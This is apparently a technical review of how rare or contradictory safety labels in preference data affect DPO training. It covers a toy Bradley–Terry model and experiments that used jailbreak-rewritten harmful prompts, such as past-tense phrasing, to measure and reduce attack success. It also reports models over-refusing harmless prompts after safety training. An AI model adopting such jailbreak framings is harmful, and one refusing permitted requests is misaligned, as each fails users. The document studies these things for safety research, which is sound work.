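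False alarms matter most in datasets where unsafe responses are rarest. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 responses are unsafe. With the error rates in the table, Perspective would catch 2 of them and wrongly flag 52 safe ones, so all but 2 of the 54 responses it flagged would be safe. An ordinary dataset would probably produce fewer false alarms, because Ji and colleagues measured the error rates on answers to harmful prompts, where even a safe answer may mention drugs or violence. But even when a classifier flags few responses as unsafe, most of the flagged responses can still be safe.

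The choice of detector also affects the Pinterest result, because that experiment's mixture included HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When Duan and colleagues checked the chosen responses in HH, Perspective flagged 4.04% as toxic and the Beaver classifier flagged 33.88%. For the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 1.58% and 8.03%.

That 8.03% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If the chosen response is unsafe in 47.08% of pairs, and the classifier flags 46.65% of unsafe responses, it should have flagged about 22% of the chosen responses even without any false alarms. The two counts may come from different samples, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. The HH figure comes from the same set of measurements, so it is safer to read it as "far more than 4%" than as exactly one third.

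The Pinterest count of fewer than 5% came from Toxic-bert, which, like Perspective, detects abusive language. The true share of responses giving dangerous help could be several times higher. This makes little difference for MODPO, because its safety scores were sparse however many dangerous answers the classifier missed. DPO learned from the responses themselves, which may have contained more contrasts between safe and unsafe behaviour than the classifier could detect. But those extra contrasts would mostly involve dangerous advice, which the Pinterest test didn't measure, and the training data probably did contain few contrasts involving abusive language.

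### Why annotators choose the less safe response

Contradictory pairs arise when an annotator gives something else more weight than safety or makes a mistake. A toxic chosen response doesn't prove that a pair is contradictory, since the rejected response may have been worse.

When preference data favour the less safe response, it is often because that response is more helpful. SafeRLHF labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so we can count how often the two conflict. Wang and colleagues started with 83,400 entries and kept only the roughly 55,000 in which the same response won on both. In the other third, the more helpful response was the less harmless one, so a developer who trained on the helpfulness labels alone would be teaching the model to prefer the less harmless response in those pairs.

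That share is higher than the 22.2% at Pinterest, as expected for a dataset full of harmful requests. If someone asks for the most effective poison, an answer that names one does what the user wanted, and a refusal does not. With separate labels for helpfulness and safety, the answer can win on helpfulness and the refusal on safety. With a single label, the result depends on how annotators weigh helpfulness against safety and on the instructions they were given. In HH, the crowdworkers working on helpfulness had no instruction to put safety first.

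The harmlessness labels in SafeRLHF only rank the two responses, so "less harmless" doesn't always mean unsafe. Some of these conflicts will be between two acceptable answers, one slightly blunter than the other, and others will be between two bad answers. If both responses explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, an annotator asked to choose the more helpful one will probably pick the clearer instructions, which are also the more dangerous. Duan and colleagues give examples from HH and PKU-SafeRLHF in which the chosen and rejected responses are both harmful.

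Other contradictory labels are errors. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a series of studies that report noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, whether the annotators were people or language models. Its definition of noise includes ambiguous preferences as well as wrong ones, so the figure isn't the share of labels that are backwards. The figure also concerns overall preference, not safety.

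Djuhera and colleagues found a similar range with a different method. They scored both responses in every pair with a reward model trained on several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model's scores matched the label in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Mismatches were less common in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot.

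Some of those disagreements may be the reward model's own errors, but at least some of the labels are arbitrary. UltraFeedback occasionally gives both responses the same score, yet one of them is still labelled as chosen. As a further check, the researchers took HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, removed the pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model, and trained two models on the rest. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.72 points for a Llama model and 0.37 for a Qwen model. These gains are small, but the models were trained on less data, which suggests that the removed pairs did more harm than good.

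When few pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response, even a high error rate produces few labels that favour the unsafe one. If 50 of 1,000 pairs are of this kind and annotators get 30% of them wrong at random, 15 pairs, or 1.5% of the dataset, will favour the unsafe response. To find out how many labels favour the less safe response, researchers need safety ratings from the annotators who chose between the responses.

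### Clinicians' votes were more often uninformative than contradictory

For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected both preferences and ratings through MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate language models' answers to medical questions. More than 700 clinicians from at least 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They picked the better of two answers and also rated answers on several criteria from −2 to +2. A negative rating meant the answer was unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable.

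The researchers then checked whether each vote matched the same clinician's ratings, using the 5,168 comparisons for which they had all the necessary information. They report how often the chosen answer was rated lower than the rejected one, and how often it was rated lower or equal. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives how often the two ratings were tied.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Equal ratings | Chosen answer rated lower | No advantage (equal or lower) |
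|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 41.5% |

Depending on the criterion, 39.0% to 46.0% of votes went to an answer with no safety advantage. In almost all of these votes, the two answers were rated equally. Such ties outnumbered votes for the lower-rated answer by about ten to one on harmlessness and almost eighteen to one on accuracy. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion.

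In Elhassan and colleagues' study, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer 93% of the time when the two answers had different harmlessness ratings, and the more accurate answer 97% of the time when the accuracy ratings differed. The study's conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety is therefore too strong for individual votes, although many of those votes carried no information about safety.

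The paper also argues from rankings of whole models. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received negative harmlessness ratings for 18.0% of its answers, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models did not all answer the same questions, and some faced harder cases than others. The researchers warn against using the figures to compare models directly.

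The 5,168 votes may also understate the number of contradictions, because the same person voted and rated, and a clinician who liked an answer may have rated it generously on everything. Separate raters would probably have found more cases in which the less safe answer won. The number of ties depends partly on the five-point scale, which can't record small differences. A tie also doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were dangerous.

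To find out what swayed the clinicians, the researchers tried to predict their votes from different features of the answers. They measured success with pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help predict the vote and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness gave a pseudo-R² of 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness gave a slightly higher value, 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731.

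The paper treats length, clarity and completeness as surface features and stresses that they explained clinicians' preferences better than safety did. The difference is small, and the two sets of features overlap heavily, since their combined score of 0.731 would have been much higher if they were unrelated. Accurate answers must often have been clear and complete too. Calling completeness a surface feature is also debatable, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign of a stroke is both incomplete and unsafe. Still, adding the other features to the safety ratings improved the predictions considerably, so clinicians were responding to more than accuracy and harmlessness.

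Excessive caution does not seem to have been the issue. Whether an answer refused or urged the user to seek urgent care barely predicted the vote (pseudo-R² = 0.0002), though few answers did either.

Winning answers tended to be longer than losing ones, which is more troubling because long answers were also more likely to be harmful. Clinicians rated 49.7% of long answers negatively for harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of short ones. Length may not be the cause, since difficult cases may both call for longer answers and lead to more mistakes. But a model trained on such votes could learn to write longer answers without becoming any safer.

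The study used preferences to evaluate models, not to train them. Its contradiction rates also can't be carried over to other datasets, because how often the labels contradict safety depends heavily on what users were asking for when the data were collected. A clinician who asks about a drug dose wants an answer that is correct and won't hurt the patient, so the more helpful answer is usually the safer one too. In SafeRLHF, many of the prompts are requests for something harmful, and helpfulness and safety conflict in about a third of the entries.

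## Should rare or contradictory safety pairs weaken training in theory?

Real preference datasets tend to have both problems: few pairs compare a safe response with an unsafe one, and in some of those the unsafe response is labeled as preferred. A simple mathematical model can separate the two effects by changing one while holding the other fixed. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and it leaves out most of what happens inside a neural network.

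### A model with one weight for safety

Suppose a dataset has $N$ preference pairs. In a share $f$ of them, one response is safe, the other is unsafe, and they are otherwise equally good. The unsafe response is labeled as preferred in a share $e$ of these safety pairs. The remaining pairs have nothing to do with safety. The only thing to learn about safety is a weight $w$, the number of points by which a safe response outscores an otherwise identical unsafe one.

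Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the safe response wins with probability $\sigma(w)$. Training matches that probability to the observed share, $1-e$, which gives

$$w = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}, \qquad \text{standard error of } w \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N f\, e\,(1-e)}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the fitted weight and the weight that unlimited data would give. The formula comes from logistic regression, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model on comparisons is logistic regression on differences in reward.

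The share of safety pairs, $f$, appears only in the standard error, so making safety pairs rarer makes the weight less certain but doesn't shrink it. Collecting more data reduces this uncertainty, which statisticians call variance. Contradictory labels change the weight itself, and collecting more pairs with the same share of contradictions won't correct this error, which is called bias.

The table uses 10,000 pairs. Its last column gives the factor by which the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a safe response over an unsafe one, $\exp(w/\beta)$ with $\beta = 0.1$.

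| Safety pairs | Unsafe response wins | Weight on safety | Standard error | Ideal change in the odds of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 22% | 1.27 | 0.11 | × 310,000 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 22% | 1.27 | 0.34 | × 310,000 |
| 500 (5%) | 45% | 0.20 | 0.09 | × 7.4 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 45% | 0.20 | 0.28 | × 7.4 |
| 500 (5%) | 50% | 0 | 0.09 | none |
| 500 (5%) | 60% | −0.41 | 0.09 | ÷ 58 |

In the first row, a model that initially chose the unsafe response 999 times out of 1,000 would end up choosing the safe one more than 99% of the time. If the safety pairs were cut to 50, the fitted weight could by chance be as low as about 0.6, the bottom of its 95% range, but even that would multiply the odds of a safe response nearly 400 times. So rarity alone doesn't explain why training would fail to make a model safer.

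Rarity weakens training more when the labels are also close to evenly split. If the unsafe response wins 22% of the time, about 14 safety pairs are enough to show with 95% confidence that the weight is positive, but if it wins 45% of the time, about 385 pairs are needed.

In this model, $e$ is a share of only the pairs that set a safe response against an unsafe one. The 22.2% that Badrinath and colleagues reported is a share of all pairs, so it is not a value for $e$, although the example uses a similar number. Their paper doesn't give $e$, which could be well below 22% or above 50%.

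### Frequency shouldn't matter if the model can represent the right answer

The published theory supports this account under strong assumptions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that fitting the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true scores when the data follow that model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that DPO finds the best policy given unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a model flexible enough to represent that policy.

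Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show when the frequency of comparisons affects what a model learns. DPO fits implicit rewards to the true preference probabilities, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. If some setting of the model's parameters matches all the probabilities at once, that setting is the best fit whatever the weights are. Otherwise, the best fit is a compromise that favours the most common comparisons.

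A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect compromise to be normal. But we can't infer from this how much safety a particular model gives up. A network with billions of parameters may be able to represent "answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones" very well, even if it can't represent every preference exactly.

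### Contradictory labels change what the model is aiming for

Contradictory labels can do harm even without such a limit on the model. Liang and colleagues prove that if annotators' labels flip at random, DPO's fitted preference probabilities move towards 50%, even with unlimited data. For example, if people truly prefer the safe response 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip, the safe response wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the weight on safety falls from 2.20 to 1.05. But random flips can't reverse a preference if fewer than half of the labels flip.

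They also make the correct weight harder to estimate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) analyses a corrected form of DPO that accounts for the flip rate. Its error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, as the standard error does in the model above, but flips at rate ε multiply the bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a flip rate of 45%, the factor is 10, so matching the bound without flips would take 100 times as many pairs.

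*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models trained for a limited number of steps. The share of comparisons these models get wrong rises towards one half as the noise rate approaches one half. Noise does less harm when the preferred and rejected examples are clearly separated.

Random flips are the mild case, because annotators who choose an unsafe response because it is helpful aren't choosing at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the chance of a flip as dependent on the content of the pair.

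A high error rate among safety pairs is easy to miss when those pairs are rare. Suppose annotators choose the unsafe response in 300 of 500 safety pairs and make no mistakes in the other 9,500 pairs. Only 3% of all labels are contradictory, so the dataset would do very well in a general quality check. But the error rate among safety pairs, $e$, is 60%, and the ideal policy makes unsafe responses much more likely.

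Flipped labels can reverse the overall preference for safety without affecting a majority of the labels that should favour it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows different error rates in the two directions. Suppose that, on reflection, annotators would prefer the safe response in 90% of safety pairs, but half of those labels flip because the unsafe answer is more detailed. If 5% of the other labels flip towards the safe response, the labels favour it in 45.5% of pairs. Liang and colleagues argue that unequal error rates make no difference in preference data, because swapping the order of the two responses also swaps the label. Their argument works for errors that depend on which response comes first, but not for errors that depend on which one is safe.

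Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a correction that gives a pair no weight when the estimated probability that its label is flipped is 50%. When the probability is higher, the correction can train against the label, whereas ordinary DPO always follows it. The correction depends on the accuracy of this estimate, which is based on the responses' length, how predictable they are to the model and the gap between their implicit rewards, none of which measures safety directly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which flips also depended on features of the responses. In these, a method designed for unreliable labels had an angle error of 0.566, compared with 0.591 for DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, none of the methods recovered the true direction.

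Some labels contradict each other because people disagree, not because anyone made a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting one set of scores to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO. Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer a detailed but dangerous answer and 40% think it could get someone killed, the dangerous answer still wins 60% of the comparisons.

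Other work on disagreement also finds that the majority tends to prevail. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward can't serve groups with different preferences, and *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B struggled with preferences that only a minority held. These results concern minority opinions, not rare topics, so they don't prove that rare safety pairs lose out too. Annotators might agree unanimously about the few bomb-making requests in a dataset, leaving no majority to outvote them. A rare topic loses out only if the model applies what it learned from other topics to it.

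### Ordinary pairs can teach the model to comply

Refusals are an obvious way for that to happen. Suppose that in the 5% of pairs that concern safety, the safe response is a refusal, which wins 78% of the time. The other 95% are harmless requests in which one response does what the user asked and the other doesn't, and compliance wins 70% of the time. Now give the model a single weight for compliance, so that it can't treat harmful requests differently. Compliance wins

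$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.22 = 0.676$$

or 67.6% of all comparisons. The model learns a weight of 0.74 in favour of compliance and applies it to harmful requests as well. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is only 0.02, so this is not bad luck with a small sample. Correcting every contradictory label wouldn't help either, since compliance would still win 66.5% of the time.

Adding safety pairs would eventually make the model refuse harmful requests, but only once they made up about 42% of the data, or 29% with perfect labels. The model would then refuse harmless requests too, because with only one weight it can't be both safe and useful.

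Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with the same structure. Three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, but the model has only one parameter, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits them by raising the probability of the first, which lowers that of the second, the best response. The average score ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes. When the other two pairs are compared equally often, this decline begins once the comparison between the first and third responses is about 3.7 times as frequent as each of the others.

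Real networks can tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, so modeling compliance as a single weight is too pessimistic. But they also learn general shortcuts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how a reward model relies on surface cues that predict the chosen response in its training data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained three reward models and tested how often each scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts.

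| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A model that kept what it learned from each set of labels completely separate could have matched the best figure in each column. The model trained on both sets scored somewhere in between. This looks like interference, meaning that what the model learns from one kind of pair changes its behaviour on another. The test probably exaggerates how much interference ordinary harmful requests would cause, because jailbreaks often disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. Harmlessness labels were also not rare in this dataset, and the experiment covered reward models, not language models trained with DPO.

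Even a model that can separate harmful requests from harmless ones may learn to do so late. If the earlier example gets a second weight that applies only to harmful requests, the best solution is to comply with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. But if both weights start at zero and have the same learning rate, the many harmless pairs at first raise the general weight much faster than the few safety pairs lower the second. Compliance with harmful requests initially grows 92% as fast as compliance with harmless ones. It takes roughly ten times as long to fall back to its starting level as the model takes to learn half of its final preference for complying with harmless requests.

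A developer who stopped training early would have a less safe model than before, even though the data favored safe responses and the model could learn to give them. This could produce a decline like the one Pinterest saw with DPO, though at Pinterest the effect would have to come from requests for insults or profanity rather than requests for dangerous advice.

### Short training favours common lessons

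The ideal policies in the first table assume that training continues until the weights settle, but DPO runs usually stop long before the odds of a safe response have risen 310,000-fold. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair initially shifts the log-odds of its chosen response by 0.01. If the unsafe response wins 22% of safety pairs, one pass through 500 of them makes safe responses about 12 times as likely relative to unsafe ones. One pass through 50 makes them only 1.3 times as likely. Both datasets have the same ideal policy, but one pass through the dataset with fewer safety pairs leaves the model much further from it.

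Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, study how behaviours compete during training. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to say yes to statements that fitted a given persona and no to statements that didn't, changing only the model's final layer. Each of these behaviours has a direction, which is the average internal representation of its "yes" statements minus that of its "no" statements. They prove that the first DPO update follows the average of these directions across all the behaviours in the training data.

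Their formula gives the behaviours equal shares, but it is easy to adapt. If safety pairs make up 5% of the data and the directions for safety and helpfulness are equally long and at right angles, the first update improves helpfulness 19 times as fast as safety. If the angle between the directions exceeds about 93 degrees, the update makes safety worse. When only 0.5% of pairs concern safety, that threshold falls to about 90.3 degrees, so even a very slight conflict is enough to make safety worse.

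Besides rarity, similarity between the "yes" and "no" statements slows learning. Im and Li found that DPO learned behaviours faster when the model represented the two kinds of statement more differently. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on how fast the weights can change, so it shows that learning must be slow when the representations are similar, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning when they differ. Their experiments support both the slow and the fast case. When they trained two behaviours together, the loss fell faster for the one their formula gave higher priority.

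For safety, this suggests that a model trained with DPO would learn to prefer a polite refusal over a stream of insults faster than it would learn to spot a dangerous dose in an otherwise sensible answer. However, the experiments used yes-or-no answers and updated one layer, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to full training on long responses.

### A few safety pairs can't cover every kind of harm

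Using a single safety weight also means assuming that what the model learns about poison applies to fraud. If it doesn't, the model has to learn each kind of harm from its own pairs. Splitting 500 safety pairs evenly among the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF leaves about 26 for each. If the unsafe response is preferred in 22% of pairs, the weight for one category is 1.27 with a standard error of 0.47, so the estimate is still usable.

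If 50 to 60 safety pairs are divided evenly among 19 categories, each category gets about three. By chance, the unsafe response would win at least two of the three in 12% of categories, so the model would probably learn to prefer unsafe responses in roughly two of the 19. Real datasets aren't divided evenly, so some categories could easily have no pairs.

If models learned nothing from one pair that applied to another, each pair would need many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that a reasonable estimate of how often people prefer one response takes 28 to 97 labels when the true probability is between 30% and 70%, depending on the confidence required. Most datasets provide only one label per pair, so preference training can only work because models generalise between pairs. That same generalisation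 allows harmless pairs to interfere with safety.

### Each cause predicts a different remedy

These mechanisms can all produce the same disappointing safety score, but they respond differently to changes in the data.

| Cause | When it applies | Should help | Shouldn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory labels | The unsafe response wins close to half of the safety pairs, or more | Correcting those labels | More pairs with the same share of contradictions |
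| Chance errors | There are too few safety pairs to average out the noise | New safety pairs | Repeating the existing ones |
| Interference | The model treats harmful and harmless requests alike | Pairs that contrast similar harmful and harmless requests | Correcting labels without changing the mixture |
| Short training | Training stops before the safety weight settles | Longer training, or repeating safety pairs | Small changes to labels that are already mostly right |
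| Poor coverage | Lessons about one kind of harm don't carry over to others | Pairs for the missing kinds | More pairs for kinds already covered |

Researchers can narrow down the cause of unsafe answers before retraining a model by checking how it ranks the safety pairs it trained on. If it ranks the safe responses higher but gives unsafe answers to new kinds of request, poor coverage is the likely problem. If it ranks the unsafe responses that annotators chose higher, it has learned the contradictory labels. If it misranks even correctly labelled pairs, interference or short training is more likely.

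DPO's decline in all five Pinterest models does not rule out chance errors. All five learned from the same dataset, so an unlucky sample of safety pairs would have skewed them all in the same way. Training on several different samples of the data would show whether the direction of the error changes.

Researchers can also measure interference inside the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) does this for each attention head, a small component that controls how a model combines information from different tokens, by comparing the update that would improve safety with the one that would improve general usefulness. The measure is $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where θ is the angle between the two updates, so it is 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are directly opposed. In the adapted version of Im and Li's formula, with 5% safety pairs, the first DPO update would reduce safety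 if the value for the whole model were above about 0.53. The published measure uses refusals and general benchmark examples, so researchers would have to recalculate it with the preference pairs to apply this threshold.

Training loss is less reliable for identifying contradictory labels. Loss tends to be higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, but Liang and colleagues show that DPO separates the two poorly before training has finished. If people prefer one response 60% of the time and 30% of labels flip, the model's preference probabilities must already be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee a lower loss on the correct label. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, so a model that has correctly learned to prefer safe responses will be pushed hardest by the pairs in which annotators chose the unsafe one.

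## What happens when the amount or mix of safety data is changed?

In the simple model above, a few hundred mostly correct safety pairs can teach a preference for safe answers, but the ordinary pairs in the training data can cancel the effect. Researchers have tested parts of this on real models by varying the size of the safety set, adding harmless examples, or changing where the responses came from.

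### Two thousand targeted pairs went a long way

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest amount of preference data that would make a finished model safer. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), all of which their developers had already trained with DPO.

The researchers collected 2,949 dangerous requests from public datasets and rewrote them in about 20 jailbreak styles, such as putting the request in the past tense. They called the resulting 61,830 prompts Egida. They ran each model on the training portion and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer. That answer became the rejected response, and another model's safe answer to the same request became the chosen response. A safety classifier and the researchers checked the safe answers.

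Apart from classification errors, every pair was therefore informative, and the model itself had written the rejected response. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 such pairs.

The test used topics and jailbreak styles that were absent from training. After training on all the pairs, attack success fell by 10% to 30% (apparently percentage points). Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 7B, which kept improving steadily with more data. Llama 8B became safer than Qwen 72B after 1,000 pairs. The largest runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

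Even 2,000 overstates the variety of the examples, because the same request can appear in up to a dozen jailbreak versions, all with the same chosen response. When the researchers varied the number of topics and jailbreak styles, the number of pairs mattered more than their variety.

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers. On a sample of 1,000 answers, it agreed with individual human raters 77.67% of the time, excluding the raters' "uncertain" verdicts. The raters agreed with each other about as often, at 75.48%. This suggests the classifier is roughly as reliable as a human rater, though it still disagreed with individual raters more than a fifth of the time.

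The gains came with more unnecessary refusals in one model. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, Llama 70B refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely sounded risky, while refusal rates in the other three models stayed fairly stable. The researchers then trained two of the models on much larger sets that included other safety data. With 50,000 examples, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of the standard harmless prompts and 70% of the hardest ones, but Qwen 72B's refusal rates barely changed. The researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include some answers that apologise and then help.

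### Which pairs matters as much as how many

Safety datasets also contain a lot of repetition. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) pooled 259,000 preference pairs from five safety datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness part of HH and a set of Egida pairs. They then tried to pick a small subset that would train a model almost as well as the whole pool.

Their method starts by running both responses in a pair through the model before DPO training. It averages the model's internal representation of each response and subtracts the rejected one from the chosen one. The result is a direction, and two pairs with nearly the same direction should teach nearly the same lesson. The method describes pair $i$ by a list of numbers $\phi_i$, which records how strongly the pair points along the main directions in the data. The length of that list, $q_i$, measures the strength of the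 pair's signal. For any two pairs it then computes

$$L_{ij} = q_i\,q_j\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i-\phi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how close two pairs must be to count as similar. The algorithm adds one pair at a time, mainly favouring the pair that most increases the determinant of the matrix $L$. For two pairs of strength 1, the determinant is $1-k^2$, where $k$ is their similarity. A near-duplicate with $k=0.9$ gives 0.19, and an unrelated pair with $k=0.1$ gives 0.99, so the algorithm prefers the unrelated one.

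The table shows average attack success on four jailbreak and harmful-request tests, converted from the published robustness scores.

| Training pairs | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 25.4% |
| 10,000 at random | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| 30,000 at random | 30.8% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 selected | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| 30,000 selected | 22.8% | 3.4% |
| All 259,000 | 25.6% | 2.3% |

Training Llama on 30,000 selected pairs, or 11.6% of the pool, gave 95% of the improvement from the full pool, and training it on 10,000 selected pairs gave 91%. Training for just as long on 30,000 random pairs gave only 28%. On Gemma, the selected pairs did better than the full pool.

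The gap between 3.4% and 2.3% is too small to mean much, since some of the tests have only 100 or 200 prompts. The 15-point gap between selected and random pairs on Llama is much harder to dismiss. That gap was narrower on Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. There, 30,000 random pairs cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 81.7% to 6.5%, and selected pairs cut it to 0.2%.

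Picking the strongest pairs without regard to overlap raised attack success from 10.5% to 25.5% on one test and from 2.9% to 21.4% on another. This fits the earlier point about coverage, since many similar pairs leave other kinds of harm uncovered. It is harder to reconcile with the Egida result that variety mattered little. The results may differ because every Egida pair contrasted a refusal or other safe answer with the model's own unsafe one, so even a narrow subset taught the model about refusing in general.

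Over-refusal changed little. The 3B Llama refused 12.8% of harmless prompts before training, 15.7% after training on the selected pairs and 16.3% after training on everything.

All five source datasets were about safety, so discarding 88% of the pairs did not make safety rarer in the training data. The experiment shows that safety sets are highly redundant, but it did not test what happens when a few safety pairs are mixed with many ordinary ones.

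### Earlier experiments found a similar threshold

SPA-VL is a safety dataset for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with DPO and PPO on between 100 and about 90,000 of its pairs. They measured unsafe answers on HarmEval, their own test of 265 questions, and attack success on AdvBench, a public set of harmful text instructions.

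| Training pairs | HarmEval, DPO | AdvBench, DPO | HarmEval, PPO | AdvBench, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 98.1% | 44.2% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 97.9% | 43.4% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 91.5% | 41.9% | 97.3% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A hundred pairs had almost no effect, and 5,000 produced most of the effect. Larger sets may also have meant more training updates, in which case the table shows the combined effect of more data and more updates.

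The dataset's statistics give a rough count of the informative pairs, those with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. A safety classifier rated 11.7% of chosen responses and 42.23% of rejected ones unsafe. If every unsafe chosen response was paired with an unsafe rejected one, 30.5% of pairs are informative. If none were, the figure is 42.2%. A typical sample of 5,000 pairs would contain about 1,500 to 2,100 informative pairs, close to the number that produced most of the difference in three of the four Egida models. The models and tests are so different that the match may be a coincidence, but in both results the useful number is in the low thousands.

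DPO also needed fewer pairs than PPO to improve safety. At 1,000 pairs, DPO had cut unsafe HarmEval answers by 18 points and PPO had cut them by about 2, though PPO caught up by 10,000 pairs. This result comes from one model, and other settings might have favoured PPO, but DPO, which learns directly from binary comparisons, was at no obvious disadvantage when safety data were scarce. The DPO model's score on Anthropic's helpfulness questions also rose from 51 with 100 pairs to 70 with 90,000, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

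An older text-only study, *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023), also used about 10,000 pairs (10,254), covering hate speech, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. The researchers started with harmful texts that people had written and trained a model to predict what prompt might have produced each one. The harmful text became the rejected response, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen one.

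Shi and colleagues used DPO to train Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on these pairs. They report that it became more harmless than Alpaca models trained on human-annotated safety preferences, without getting worse at ordinary tasks. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of safety pairs, because the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels also changed. The result may be due to a stronger contrast within each pair. Annotators comparing two outputs from the same model will often see similar answers, while hate speech is clearly different from a GPT-4 refusal.

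### Adding ordinary data can weaken safety, but it also prevents over-refusal

The closest thing to a dilution test is in an appendix to the Egida paper. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed their safety pairs with Infinity-Preference, a general-purpose preference dataset, and trained on mixtures containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% general pairs. Attack success rose with the share of general pairs. They advise keeping general data out of safety training altogether.

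One of their graphs compares runs with the same total number of pairs. Each general pair replaces a safety pair, so a worse result might just mean that the model saw fewer safety examples. Another graph compares runs with the same number of safety pairs, with general pairs added to some. The researchers write that every run with general data did worse than the alternative. If that includes the second comparison, a shortage of safety pairs can't be the reason, and the general pairs must have interfered with what the safety pairs taught.

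However, the paper shows the size of the loss only in graphs, and its mixtures had a far larger share of safety data than ordinary datasets do. The smallest nonzero share of safety pairs was 25%, while fewer than 10% of pairs in the Pinterest data could have contained an unsafe response. The appendix also compares the mixtures only on attack success, so it doesn't show whether the general pairs kept the model from over-refusing.

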